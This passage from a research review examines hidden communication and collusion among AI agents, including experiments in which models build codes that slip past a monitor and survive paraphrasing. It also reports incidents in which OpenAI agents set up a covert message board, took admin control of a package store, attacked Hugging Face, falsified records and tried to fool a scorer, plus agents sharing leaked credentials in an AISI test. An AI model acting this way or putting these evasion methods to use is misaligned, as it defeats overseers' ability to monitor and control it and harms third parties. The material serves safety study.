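Giving each account its own cache closes this channel between accounts, but an intermediary can reopen it. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts when customers used the providers directly. It did find sharing at all three when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards many customers' requests under its own credentials. The requests appeared to come from a single customer, so the providers had no reason to separate them.

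In the test through Groq, every request reused cached text from another OpenRouter account, compared with 4.8% of requests through OpenAI. The tests covered one model per provider. Ordinary replies from both providers stated the number of cached tokens, so detecting the reuse did not require measuring time. Accounts were isolated again when customers supplied their own provider credentials. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter, which acknowledged the report but did not respond after receiving access to the code.

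For a team of agents, the account boundary matters more than the gateway. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, point out that isolation by account does not separate teams, users or sessions within an account. A and B will often run under the same account. The designer can ask for a separate cache for each agent, but then loses the savings from sharing.

Some researchers have tried to keep a shared cache while disguising its effects. Sun and Xiao prove that such a cache cannot give customers faster replies without leaving a signal. If a customer cannot tell whether anyone else has sent a text, having that text in the cache cannot speed up the customer's replies. The provider can still save computation, but only by delaying the replies that the cache would have made faster.

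### Encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words of a conversation but usually not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. Many services send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, so the packets' size and timing reflect the text. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes early work in which Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of encrypted responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

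In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether a network observer could identify conversations on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They recorded traffic from 28 models answering questions on this topic and on thousands of others. They scored the observer on how many target conversations it found and how many false alarms it raised, with 100% for a perfect observer and about 50% for guessing. The observer scored above 97% on 17 models (the paper's text gives 98%, which its results table does not support), and its lowest score was 71.2%. The researchers also estimated that, for 17 models, an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations without false alarms even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic, but they extrapolated this from a much smaller sample.

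OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not answer. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of a reply. On one model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, nevertheless judge that exploiting the remaining risk is probably not practical with current techniques. Sending at least five tokens together removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested, though not for GPT-4o mini. They collected their main results before the fixes, so the high scores do not describe the current services.

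An observer can also infer what a team of agents is working on from its encrypted traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) recorded encrypted traffic between teams of two to five agents and the model they used. A classifier used this traffic to identify which of ten kinds of task a team was doing, with about 85% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. With only one agent's traffic, accuracy was 66.5% when the agents all talked to each other and 78% when they communicated through a central planner.

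Hiding packet sizes would not have been enough to conceal the kind of task, because the classifier could identify it with 54% to 59% accuracy from timing and the pattern of exchanges alone. But this was a laboratory test in which every agent ran on the same small model and the classifier had seen labelled examples of all ten kinds of task. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained the classifier on one team structure and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. An observer of an unfamiliar system would probably do worse.

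### What an agent would learn in normal work

The timing and traffic studies tested what outside attackers could recover by recording a network connection or sending requests purely to measure the replies. An agent that only handles cases does neither, so the studies' accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether it would learn of an audit.

B can still pick up cruder versions of the same signals in the course of its work. It may see when A's message arrived, how long the message is, or how many cached tokens a model call used. Suppose A takes more than a minute on 70% of audited cases but on only 30% of unaudited ones. B can then score 0.7 by being careful whenever A is slow, and it needs only a clock or a timestamp to do so. Shared infrastructure can also reveal information, as when OpenAI's agents noticed one another through a shared package store.

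Combining answers is closer to normal work. Ogundoyin and Ikram class the experiment by Patil and colleagues as a test of an active attacker. That is right for the sensitive scenarios, but the harmless ones required combining answers in the same way for a legitimate purpose, and the questioner succeeded in 53% to 76% of them, even with a plan to follow. An agent that gathers facts from other agents to do its job may therefore piece together a withheld fact in the process.

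Stand-in variables take the least effort to use because they are already among the agent's inputs. Khan and colleagues asked the model to infer each attribute, so their results show what a model can infer, but not how often it does so unasked. An agent trained on a reward may not need to form an explicit belief about the attribute. If care leads to higher reward more often with large clients, training can teach B to be careful with them, even if B never represents the idea of an audit.

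### Removing more than the link

After deleting the direct information link, a designer can sometimes remove the correlation too. If the auditor chose cases at random, then client size, arrival time and file length would no longer predict an audit, and B could keep all three inputs. But the auditor could no longer concentrate on risky cases. A designer can't randomize race or age, so they have to remove or blur the inputs that correlate with them, some of which the agent may need for its permitted task.

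In both situations, the useful measurement is how well the withheld fact can be predicted from all of B's inputs together, including timestamps, message lengths and usage figures as well as the case data. If a simple predictor does well, B can do at least as well. If the predictor does no better than chance, the designer has weaker evidence that B can't infer the fact, because B may be better at finding patterns.

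When several agents give B answers, protecting the secret requires a record of everything B has learned, whoever supplied it. In the coin-toss example, the planning agent cannot know that its remark lets B work out the secret unless it knows that B has the case number.

To limit timing leaks, the designer can give A and B separate caches, remove usage figures from replies and release A's messages at fixed intervals. The intervals hide A's delays only if they are as long as its slowest cases take, so B must wait that long even when A finishes early.

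## Experiments on deliberate signalling and hidden messages between models

An agent can infer an audit on its own from a client's size or a slow reply, but deliberate signalling requires a second agent. Researchers have mostly used separate experiments to study whether language models can signal to each other unnoticed and whether they choose to.

### Early evidence

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, tested the models of that time on the skills needed for hidden communication. The models had limited ability, although GPT-4 showed a marked improvement. This ability rose with general capability, and it rose faster than the ability of equally capable models to detect the messages. Motwani and colleagues also point out that agents do better by colluding secretly than by working honestly if collusion helps them reach their main goal and they are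 penalised only when caught. Optimisation towards a badly specified reward can produce the same behaviour even in agents with no wish to deceive anyone.

Two later studies looked separately at requests to hide information and at optimisation pressure. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zolkowski and colleagues asked models to hide information in ordinary text, and that some managed it even when nobody supplied a code. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) reports that Mathew and colleagues studied models that had not been asked, and found that hidden collusion can emerge from misspecified rewards and can survive paraphrasing. In Mathew and colleagues' experiments, however, the optimisation came from outside the conversation. Either training changed the models' weights, or separate learner models read batches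 of labelled results and rewrote the agents' instructions.

Studies like these commonly count a hidden message as sent only if the receiver can reproduce it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, show that this count can mislead in both directions. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash hide messages in 7,200 texts, then checked the texts with both a receiving model and a program. In 168 texts, the program could reconstruct the message but the receiver could not. On one set of 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku one, so a failed test may mean only that the tester chose a poor receiver.

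A correct answer can also mislead, because the receiver may not have read the hidden message from the text. To test this, an experimenter has to change the hidden message and see whether the answer changes with it. When the researchers altered one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini still returned the original message 44 times, perhaps because it corrected the change as if it were a misprint. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

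### A code that develops during ordinary work

Dineen and colleagues asked whether two agents could develop a hidden code without training, an outside optimiser or an opportunity to agree on one. In their main experiment, a security company investigates an incident for a customer. One of four connections is malicious, and only the company's agent, the sender, knows which. Its instructions are to keep this finding confidential and to summarise a fixed public report in one sentence of 12 to 20 words. The customer's agent, the receiver, reads the sentence and blocks one connection. The two agents score a point if the receiver blocks the malicious one.

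A monitor reads every sentence before delivery. It sees the public report but not the secret or any earlier exchange, and it has instructions to block coded messages, apparent disclosures and anything the report does not support. After each round, both agents learn whether the team scored, and the sender also sees which connection the receiver blocked. Each agent keeps a record of its own rounds, but its weights and instructions never change.

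The senders were Sol, Terra and Luna from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each played ten games, with Sol always as the receiver and the monitor. After 60 rounds, the researchers ran 16 final checks per game and repeated them with two controls. In one, they replaced the sender's sentence with the same standard reply for every secret. In the other, the receiver got the original sentence but had no record of earlier rounds. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

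| Sender | Secret recovered | With a standard reply | Without the receiver's history | Final messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 27.5% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 20.6% | 26.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 21.2% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 25.6% | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 80.0% |

With Sol or Terra as sender, the secret reached the receiver in all ten games. When the researchers swapped in sentences that Sol had written for a different secret, the receiver followed the substituted sentences in all 160 decisions. This is the kind of check needed for the misprint problem, and it shows that the receiver was reading the secret from the wording.

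The three weaker results have different explanations. Luna's messages nearly always arrived, but the receiver learned nothing from them. Sonnet scored below chance because the checks rejected nine tenths of its final messages, and each rejection counted as a failure. Its low score doesn't show that it protected the secret. In a simpler game without a monitor, described below, Sonnet's choices let Sol recover the secret in 49% to 65% of final checks. Opus succeeded in three of ten games, and in one of those its code was plain enough for the receiver to identify 13 of 16 secrets without any history.

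The monitor did not fully enforce its instructions. Dineen and colleagues reviewed the 320 final sentences from Sol and Terra and set aside 92 that made claims beyond the report or contained a recognisable code, all of which the monitor had approved. But the leak didn't depend on those sentences. On the remaining 228, the receiver identified 220 secrets with its history and only 63 without it.

Those 228 sentences were faithful summaries, and the ones for different secrets could differ only in small, ordinary choices of phrasing. They carried hidden meaning because particular phrasings had gone with particular secrets in earlier rounds. A monitor that reads one sentence at a time has no access to that association, but someone with records of those rounds might. In the game without a monitor, a simple program looked up each sentence in the receiver's history and chose the guess that had most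 often succeeded. It identified 61.3% of the secrets, close to the receiver's own 64.7%.

### How one bit of feedback teaches a code

The simpler game shows more clearly how the agents learn. Each round, the sender picks one of four supplied summaries of a report, listed in a new random order, and the receiver guesses which of four values the sender holds. After 24 rounds, six of nine pairings of models finished above chance, and Sol paired with Sol reached 95% accuracy.

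There are 24 ways to match four values one to one with four sentences. After a correct guess, the receiver knows what that sentence means and can rule out that meaning for the other three. After a wrong guess, it can rule out only one meaning for that sentence. Dineen and colleagues calculate that a receiver reasoning perfectly about a sender with a fixed code would average 71% after four rounds and 97% after eight. Pairs of Sol agents reached only 54% after eight rounds, but their senders did not start with a fixed code.

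The audit would take less time to learn because two possible facts and two possible messages allow only two codes. If A is consistent, B can identify its code after one round of truthful feedback.

When the sender writes its own sentences, the same sentence may never appear twice. If a trillion sentences were equally likely, a receiver that treated each one separately would still do no better than chance after 24 rounds. Sol's success in the incident task therefore implies that senders kept to a limited range of phrasings and that the receiver could generalise from one sentence to similar ones.

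The researchers then removed feedback or memory to see what the code depended on. Each row below compares games from the same experiment, so the figures for the unchanged game differ between rows.

| Change to the game | Sender and receiver | Recovery in the unchanged game | Recovery after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback stops after round 8 | Sol and Sol | 87.5% | 58.1% |
| No feedback at all | Sonnet 5 and Sol | 64.7% | 25.0% |
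| Scores drawn at random from earlier rounds | Sonnet 5 and Sol | 53.3% | 24.0% |
| Sender has no history | Sol and Sol | 94.7% | 38.8% |
| Receiver has no history | Sol and Sol | 94.7% | 24.7% |

The pairs whose feedback stopped after round 8 were at 53.8% by then. They kept roughly what they had learned but made little further progress. Random scores helped no more than having no feedback, so the feedback has to be true. The receiver's memory mattered more than the sender's, because a sender without a history still kept using the same sentence for one of the four values.

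These results do not show whether the sender intends to signal. Its wording can vary with the secret just because the secret is in its prompt, and a sender that sees its past messages may repeat phrases from successful ones without planning to break the rule. Intent matters when judging the model, but it does not change how well the restriction works, because the receiver learns the secret either way.

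Agents can also start with some agreement about what messages mean. In a separate set of games, Dineen and colleagues permitted signalling and asked the agents to match values with sentences in the way they thought another agent would. For sentences about the weather, Sol senders and receivers that had never interacted chose the same assignment every time. When a sender used this assignment, a new receiver understood it perfectly from the start. When the sender used a conflicting assignment, the receiver got every value wrong before play, but feedback had corrected the mistake by round eight. For sentences about an inspection, which suggest no obvious order, a new receiver started at chance.

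### Paraphrasing

Paraphrasing every message might remove a secret hidden in the wording, but Motwani and colleagues argued in 2024 that this would not be enough, because a sender can still signal through its choice of what to say. They also argued that paraphrasing often makes agents worse at their task.

Dineen and colleagues tested paraphrasing in two ways. A separate Sol agent, which saw only the public report and the message, rewrote each sentence after the monitor approved it. In the first test, it rewrote only the final messages of the ten finished Sol games. Recovery fell from 98.8% to 45%, leaving the receiver with a little over a quarter of the value of knowing the secret.

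In the second test, the paraphraser rewrote every message in three new games, from the first exchange onward. At round 20, the agents were behind those in three matched games without rewriting. By round 60, they recovered the secret in 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% of checks, against 100% in each matched game. They had learned a code that survived the paraphraser, and the receiver kept between two thirds and five sixths of the secret's value. A developer who tested a paraphraser only on an established code would overestimate how well it blocks hidden messages between agents that work with it from the start.

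The paraphraser also changed facts, which weakens this evidence. In 45 of the 160 rewrites in the first test, it described logs as under active review when the original message said only that they were available or awaiting review. It made 74 such additions in the three long games. The receiver may have learned some of the secret from these altered claims, which a more careful paraphraser would not have made. Only ten of the 48 final checks in the long games used messages that stayed within the report and kept the same facts after rewriting. The receiver got nine of these right, compared with two when it had no history and six with a standard reply. Ten checks from two games are too few to show how much of the hidden information a faithful paraphraser would block.

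### Willingness to collude

The incident experiment tested whether agents could share the secret when they had a reason to. Other researchers have given agents a way to collude that takes little skill, to see whether they use it.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents do cooperative tasks such as dividing up software tickets. They gave two randomly chosen members a private channel, with neutral instructions that did not suggest working against the others. They measured changes in two scores across 19 models. A judge model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and the other score used the agents' actions to measure whether the pair came closer than their teammates to the best results open to them.

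With the private channel, the judge's ratings rose by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage in actions rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment detected no effect on what the agents did. According to the abstract, most models show a propensity to collude. For actions, the evidence is that 11 of the 19 models had an advantage above zero, but about half would by chance. GPT-4.1-mini did show a gain in a larger follow-up, but the researchers had picked it because its first result was high.

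Even the rise in collusive talk is hard to interpret. In one message that Nakamura and colleagues present as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task and suggests that it and the other agent avoid duplicating work, as good teammates also would. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of an extra channel. Explicit instructions to favour the pair had a much larger effect, raising the judge's rating by at least one point for 15 of the 19 models, compared with two under neutral instructions.

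Agents that compete with one another are more willing to take a secret advantage. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered players in two games either a private channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the pair. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others, and players could refuse without penalty. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but both often accepted the same private access when the offer didn't call it unfair. They accepted harmless tools less often under the same wording, so they were not simply agreeing to everything.

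Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the offers with four newer models in one of the games, a card game in which players bluff about their cards. The table shows how often each model accepted the private channel.

| Model | Described as unfair | Described neutrally | Described neutrally, and an evaluator can see the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
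| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 82% |

Sonnet 5 also refused the neutral offer when the prompt said that an evaluator could not see its decision, so merely mentioning an evaluator was enough to make it refuse. The researchers later asked models that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had done so. When the observer could see only the model's public report, Sonnet 5 always denied it, the two OpenAI models sometimes did, and Opus 5 never did. Denials almost disappeared when the observer could check the record. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting some fair tools, so its denials do not show that it regarded the secret channel as wrong.

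Zeng and Rudzicz followed agents through whole games and found that they leaked information through the channels they had accepted. In the card game, where each player's hand is withheld from the others, 79.6% of the 1,869 private messages revealed a hand. Partners also agreed not to challenge each other, and the colluding players' average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. All four models in these games were small and open-weight, so the figures may not apply to stronger models.

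A model's willingness to collude in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Sol turned down 94% of the channels that Zeng and Rudzicz labelled unfair, yet it passed on the confidential finding in all ten of its incident games. One possible reason is that a model offered a secret channel faces a single, visible choice, whereas a code in ordinary summaries can develop from many small choices of wording, none of which looks like a decision to collude.

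### Whether the results would hold outside the laboratory

In the incident task, the agents can score only by breaking the confidentiality rule or guessing well. The sender is instructed to maximise the team's score while following all task rules, so a strong incentive conflicts with a one-sentence rule. This design arguably invites the leak, but a designer can create the same conflict unintentionally, because a shared reward gives A a motive to pass on any withheld fact that would help B. The agents do not need to have the incentive fully explained, either. In the game with four supplied summaries, pairs of Sol agents learned the code without knowing how the researchers calculated the score they were meant to maximise.

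The objection does limit what the experiments show, because no code formed when the scores did not depend on whether the receiver was right. The experiments are evidence about teams whose results depend on the withheld fact, and give little reason to expect a code in other teams.

Each secret was also only two bits long, one of four equally likely values. This is reassuring about large files, but not about short facts, such as whether there is an audit.

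Agents may be able to pass larger secrets when they share expectations. With signalling permitted and no monitor, pairs of Sol agents communicated one of 64 values (six bits) with 87.5% to 90.6% accuracy before any interaction, and at least 96.9% after 24 rounds. But a receiver facing an unfamiliar assignment of the same size had reached only 3.1% accuracy by then. Nobody has shown that agents can pass secrets of this size past a monitor when their instructions forbid it.

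Feedback after every round may be rarer in practice than in these games. A receiver that never learns whether it was right cannot learn a code it did not already expect, as the games without feedback show. But many agents see results, such as whether a test passed or a customer accepted the work. In the audit, B's reward is the feedback. Feedback matters mainly while the code is forming. In the incident games' final checks, which gave no new feedback, a receiver whose history held only the last eight rounds still identified about 96% of the secrets.

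### Which conditions seem necessary

The evidence is strongest that the sender needs some freedom in what it sends, since a standard reply reduced recovery to about chance, and that the receiver needs either a memory of earlier exchanges or an expectation it shares with the sender. Truthful feedback seems necessary only when the agents lack a shared expectation.

Ability also matters, because Luna never established a code under conditions in which Sol and Terra always did. Dineen and colleagues suggest that some models may have crossed a capability threshold, but they tested only five senders, all paired with one receiver, which is limited evidence for where that threshold lies. A motive is probably necessary too, but the random scores removed both useful feedback and the link between reward and secret, so they cannot show which mattered.

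These conditions may not be sufficient. In an earlier version of the free-form task, where the sender's instructions permitted signalling, all seven pairs of Sol agents developed a code. In a version that required confidentiality, only two of twenty did. The second version also changed the public report, the monitor and the feedback to the sender, so the confidentiality rule may not have caused the drop. The later incident task also required confidentiality, but the secret got through in all ten Sol games. Small features of a task can determine whether a code forms, and a designer cannot assume that a result from one system will hold in another.

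## Observed cases: the OpenAI agents' message board and coded bids in auctions

In the experiments on hidden messages, researchers gave two agents a channel and a reason to use it. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents it had meant to isolate from one another had made their own channel and used it for about ten weeks, with one short break. OpenAI had intended to withhold from each agent everything the others knew, even the fact that they existed.

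### A shared package store

OpenAI runs each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. The agents still need software packages, so OpenAI supplied these from one internal store, which ran a commercial product called Artifactory, and gave many runs the same credentials for it. The store gave agents an unintended way to communicate, because they could read what others had written there.

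The store also had a side channel, because it did not keep its users' activity separate. An agent could see which packages others had fetched, and so infer that other agents were running, before any of them had written a message. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

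### From the first note to the new board

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because the credentials for fetching packages also let them write files.

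Staff noticed parts of this activity. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board. On 27 June, responders to a security alert found that agents in a cybersecurity test were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant the board was.

The agents' heavy use of the store made it unavailable late on 4 July. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, removed the shared credentials from new runs and restricted the requests that agents could make. It started a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased all the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July.

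By 8 July, the agents were communicating again. They created directories instead of writing files, and used the directory names as messages. This required only the permissions for installing packages. The main board began late that evening, when an agent asked for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

OpenAI had deleted the old messages and blocked the known routes, but agents could still write something in the store that others could read. They may also have learned to look for such a place. The research model behind most of the activity had trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that its training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, an effect that erasing the board does not undo.

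Agents can also read information in shared storage after the agent that wrote it has stopped running. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI then removed the store from the research environment.

### What the group could learn

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its production systems.

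The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string called a flag. Within an hour of the main board's first message, one agent had posted a theory of how the flags were generated, and another agent later confirmed it.

The agents found it harder to discover how the scorer worked, because it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. Some agents got round this by leaving behind small programs that would report to the board when the scorer ran, for other agents to read. On 11 July, one of these reports revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

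Letting an agent learn a fact once it is too late to act on it is safe only if the agent cannot tell others who can still act on it. Suppose the auditor checks cases in batches, and agents find out about an audit only after finishing a case. The first agent to finish in a batch cannot use the information, but it can warn all the others.

The board also spread a mistake. The agents concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the check they expected. They also tried to restrict information themselves. Agents that had seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

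Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But the agents had found no general method of fooling the scorer by 13 July, and the researchers say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

### Why agents with separate tasks helped one another

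Impossible tasks brought many agents to the board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If that figure counts each task once, agents discussed only about 15 of the other 700. The first note in May likewise came from an agent whose task depended on a file it could not reach.

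Time probably contributed too. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board, and an agent that cannot solve its task has more time to find the board. The effects of task difficulty and persistence are therefore hard to separate.

An impossible task explains why an agent would ask for help, but not why others would give it. Each agent had its own task and score, so the second condition for signalling, that the sender has a stake in the receiver's decision, seems not to hold. The agents did have some common interest, since a general way to fool the scorer would have helped everyone with an impossible task. Yet most shared their discoveries without any clear benefit to their own task, and explicit trades were rare. Some even ran experiments for the group when doing so was likely to ruin their own chances. Many of these agents had little to lose, because they had little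 budget left or thought the scorer would reject them anyway, but at least one still had a very large budget.

OpenAI believes that this behaviour generalised from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is beneficial. If so, the agents share information from habit rather than for gain, and Pfeffer and Gal's theorem does not cover such agents. Giving them separate rewards may not stop them from sharing.

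The agents still acted partly out of self-interest. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. An agent could be counted under more than one motive.

OpenAI does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself. It trains its frontier models to delegate work and exchange information through a dedicated tool, but objects to agents with independent tasks collaborating through other channels. This distinction is reasonable, but a designer who relies on it needs agents that respect it. At least one agent saw the problem, reasoning that the board was risky because its task had not told agents to help each other. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to other agents'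 misconduct, and none that tried to.

The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence for the message counts. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove non-public information, though they report that it made no undisclosed removals that mattered to their conclusions. The investigation's scope excluded the earlier events in training and whether the case was part of a wider pattern.

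### Why the agents did not need hidden messages

The agents wrote their messages in abbreviated English, and anyone who listed the store's directories could have read them. The agents did not need steganography, because nobody was routinely reading that channel. In Forlini (2026), *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says he is surprised that leading laboratories do not analyse their agents' logs.

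The agents did try to conceal things where they expected a reader. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified records of the agents' actions. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests of a technique for deceiving the scorer. Sol had also developed hidden codes in laboratory games with a monitor. The plain language on the board is therefore no evidence that these models could not hide their messages, or would not have if someone had been reading them.

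On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, a precaution that Simmons's prisoners needed. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. Signing could also stop overseers from posing as fellow agents, as Schroeder de Witt had warned. The protection was partial, because a shared signature showed only that two messages came from the same key holder, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

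### Shared accounts in a British test

AISI, a government body, documented a second case that also involved agents on separate runs of a test. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, in which seven models were deliberately given access to the open internet. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

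According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent running Mythos 5 published its account credentials so that agents in other runs could find them. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, later recovered and used the leaked access. Diversity among the models, one of Drexler's safeguards, did not prevent access from passing between them.

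AISI's account also suggests that agents may take unsanctioned actions even when the task is not impossible. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But in others, agents took such actions even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it as intended.

### Bids that named a market

Unlike OpenAI's agents, which used a channel that nobody was reading, firms in the American spectrum auctions of the 1990s signalled to each other through their bids, which the regulator and all their rivals could read.

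In 1994, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning licences to use radio frequencies. Its rules banned firms that had applied for the same markets from discussing their bidding strategies. But it sold many licences at once, over many rounds, and after each round it published every bid and the bidder's name.

Bids were in whole dollars and often ran into the millions, so the last three digits cost a firm almost nothing. Each market had a number from 1 to 493, and a firm could end a bid with the number of a market it wanted a rival to leave. These digits could carry about nine bits and added less than $1,000 to the bid. Like the bill in Lampson's confinement problem, a bid was a number that one party had to send and another had to see, and it could be more precise than its purpose required.

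In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) searched the 23,157 bids in an auction held from August 1996 to January 1997. In one contest, USWest and McLeod both wanted market 378, Rochester, Minnesota. USWest bid $313,378, a figure ending in Rochester's market number, for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod's bid of $287,000 had led for 35 rounds. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to regain the lead there. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another Iowa market where McLeod was leading. McLeod then stopped bidding for Rochester.

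The digits made the reason for the punishment clear, but firms could also punish a rival without them. Cramton and Schwartz identified 37 episodes of retaliation, 23 with coded digits and 14 without. The retaliating firm won the licence it wanted in 12 of the episodes with coded digits and 7 of those without. The samples are small, and coded bids were easier to find, but the comparison does not suggest that the code was essential.

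Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly. They won 476 of the 1,479 licences, or about 40% of the spectrum for sale, weighted by population. On two of the three frequency blocks, they paid $2.50 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for other bidders. After adjusting for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz found that the six paid significantly less on all three blocks.

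However, firms did not pay appreciably less than predicted for the licences they won after successful signals. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that firms signalled where competition was strongest, and that the threat of retaliation may have lowered prices even where nobody retaliated. They describe their evidence as circumstantial and make no claim about what the bidders intended.

### What the regulator changed

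In *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Bajari and Yeo (2008) examine two changes the FCC made. From its sixteenth auction onwards, the FCC made bidders choose an amount from a short menu, so they could no longer put a market number in the last digits. In its 2008 auction, it also hid bidders' identities until the auction ended. Jump bids, defined here as bids more than 5% above the minimum, can serve as signals. The table shows how often firms made them.

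| Auction began | Amounts from a menu | Identities hidden | Jump bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | No | No | 4.3% |
| 2000 | Yes | No | 1.0% |
| 2006 | Yes | No | 1.1% |
| 2008 | Yes | Yes | 0.03% |

The last figure is weak evidence about the effect of hiding identities, because the 2008 menu had at most three amounts, compared with nine in 2000 and 2006.

Bidders continued to retaliate after the menus were introduced. In 2006, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for Hawaii. T-Mobile responded by bidding again for Hawaii and also for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was leading and T-Mobile had never bid. Cavalier regained the lead in Columbia and never bid for Hawaii again. As in the laboratory experiments, participants could still choose which message to send when the form of the message was restricted.

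Using their strictest definition, Bajari and Yeo counted 38 episodes of retaliation in 2006 and 17 in 2008. Firms placed more than twice as many bids in 2008, so the rate per bid fell by about four fifths. The 2008 bidders could not see whom they were outbidding, so some of the 17 episodes may have been coincidences, and so may some of the 38.

Bajari and Yeo conclude that the changes appear to have made collusion harder, but caution that the firms, the licences and the minimum opening bids also differed between auctions. Some bidders argued that hiding identities would hurt small firms, whose lenders wanted to see what others were willing to pay.

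### What the cases show about frequency

The AI incidents show that agents can turn a shared tool into a message channel without being asked, but they do not show how often this happens in other systems.

Counting the agents involved overstates the evidence. Most of the 1,200 agents at OpenAI joined a board that already existed, so they were not independent cases of agents inventing one. The cases in AISI's test were not all independent either. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, including 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, but some of the agents had used accounts or files that others had left behind.

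The rate of participation at OpenAI is also uncertain. Wijk and colleagues found most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with the board, and they say only that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The share that took part was therefore at most about 12%, and may have been closer to 1%. Even an exact figure would apply only to cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off, and OpenAI's tests also included many impossible tasks. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

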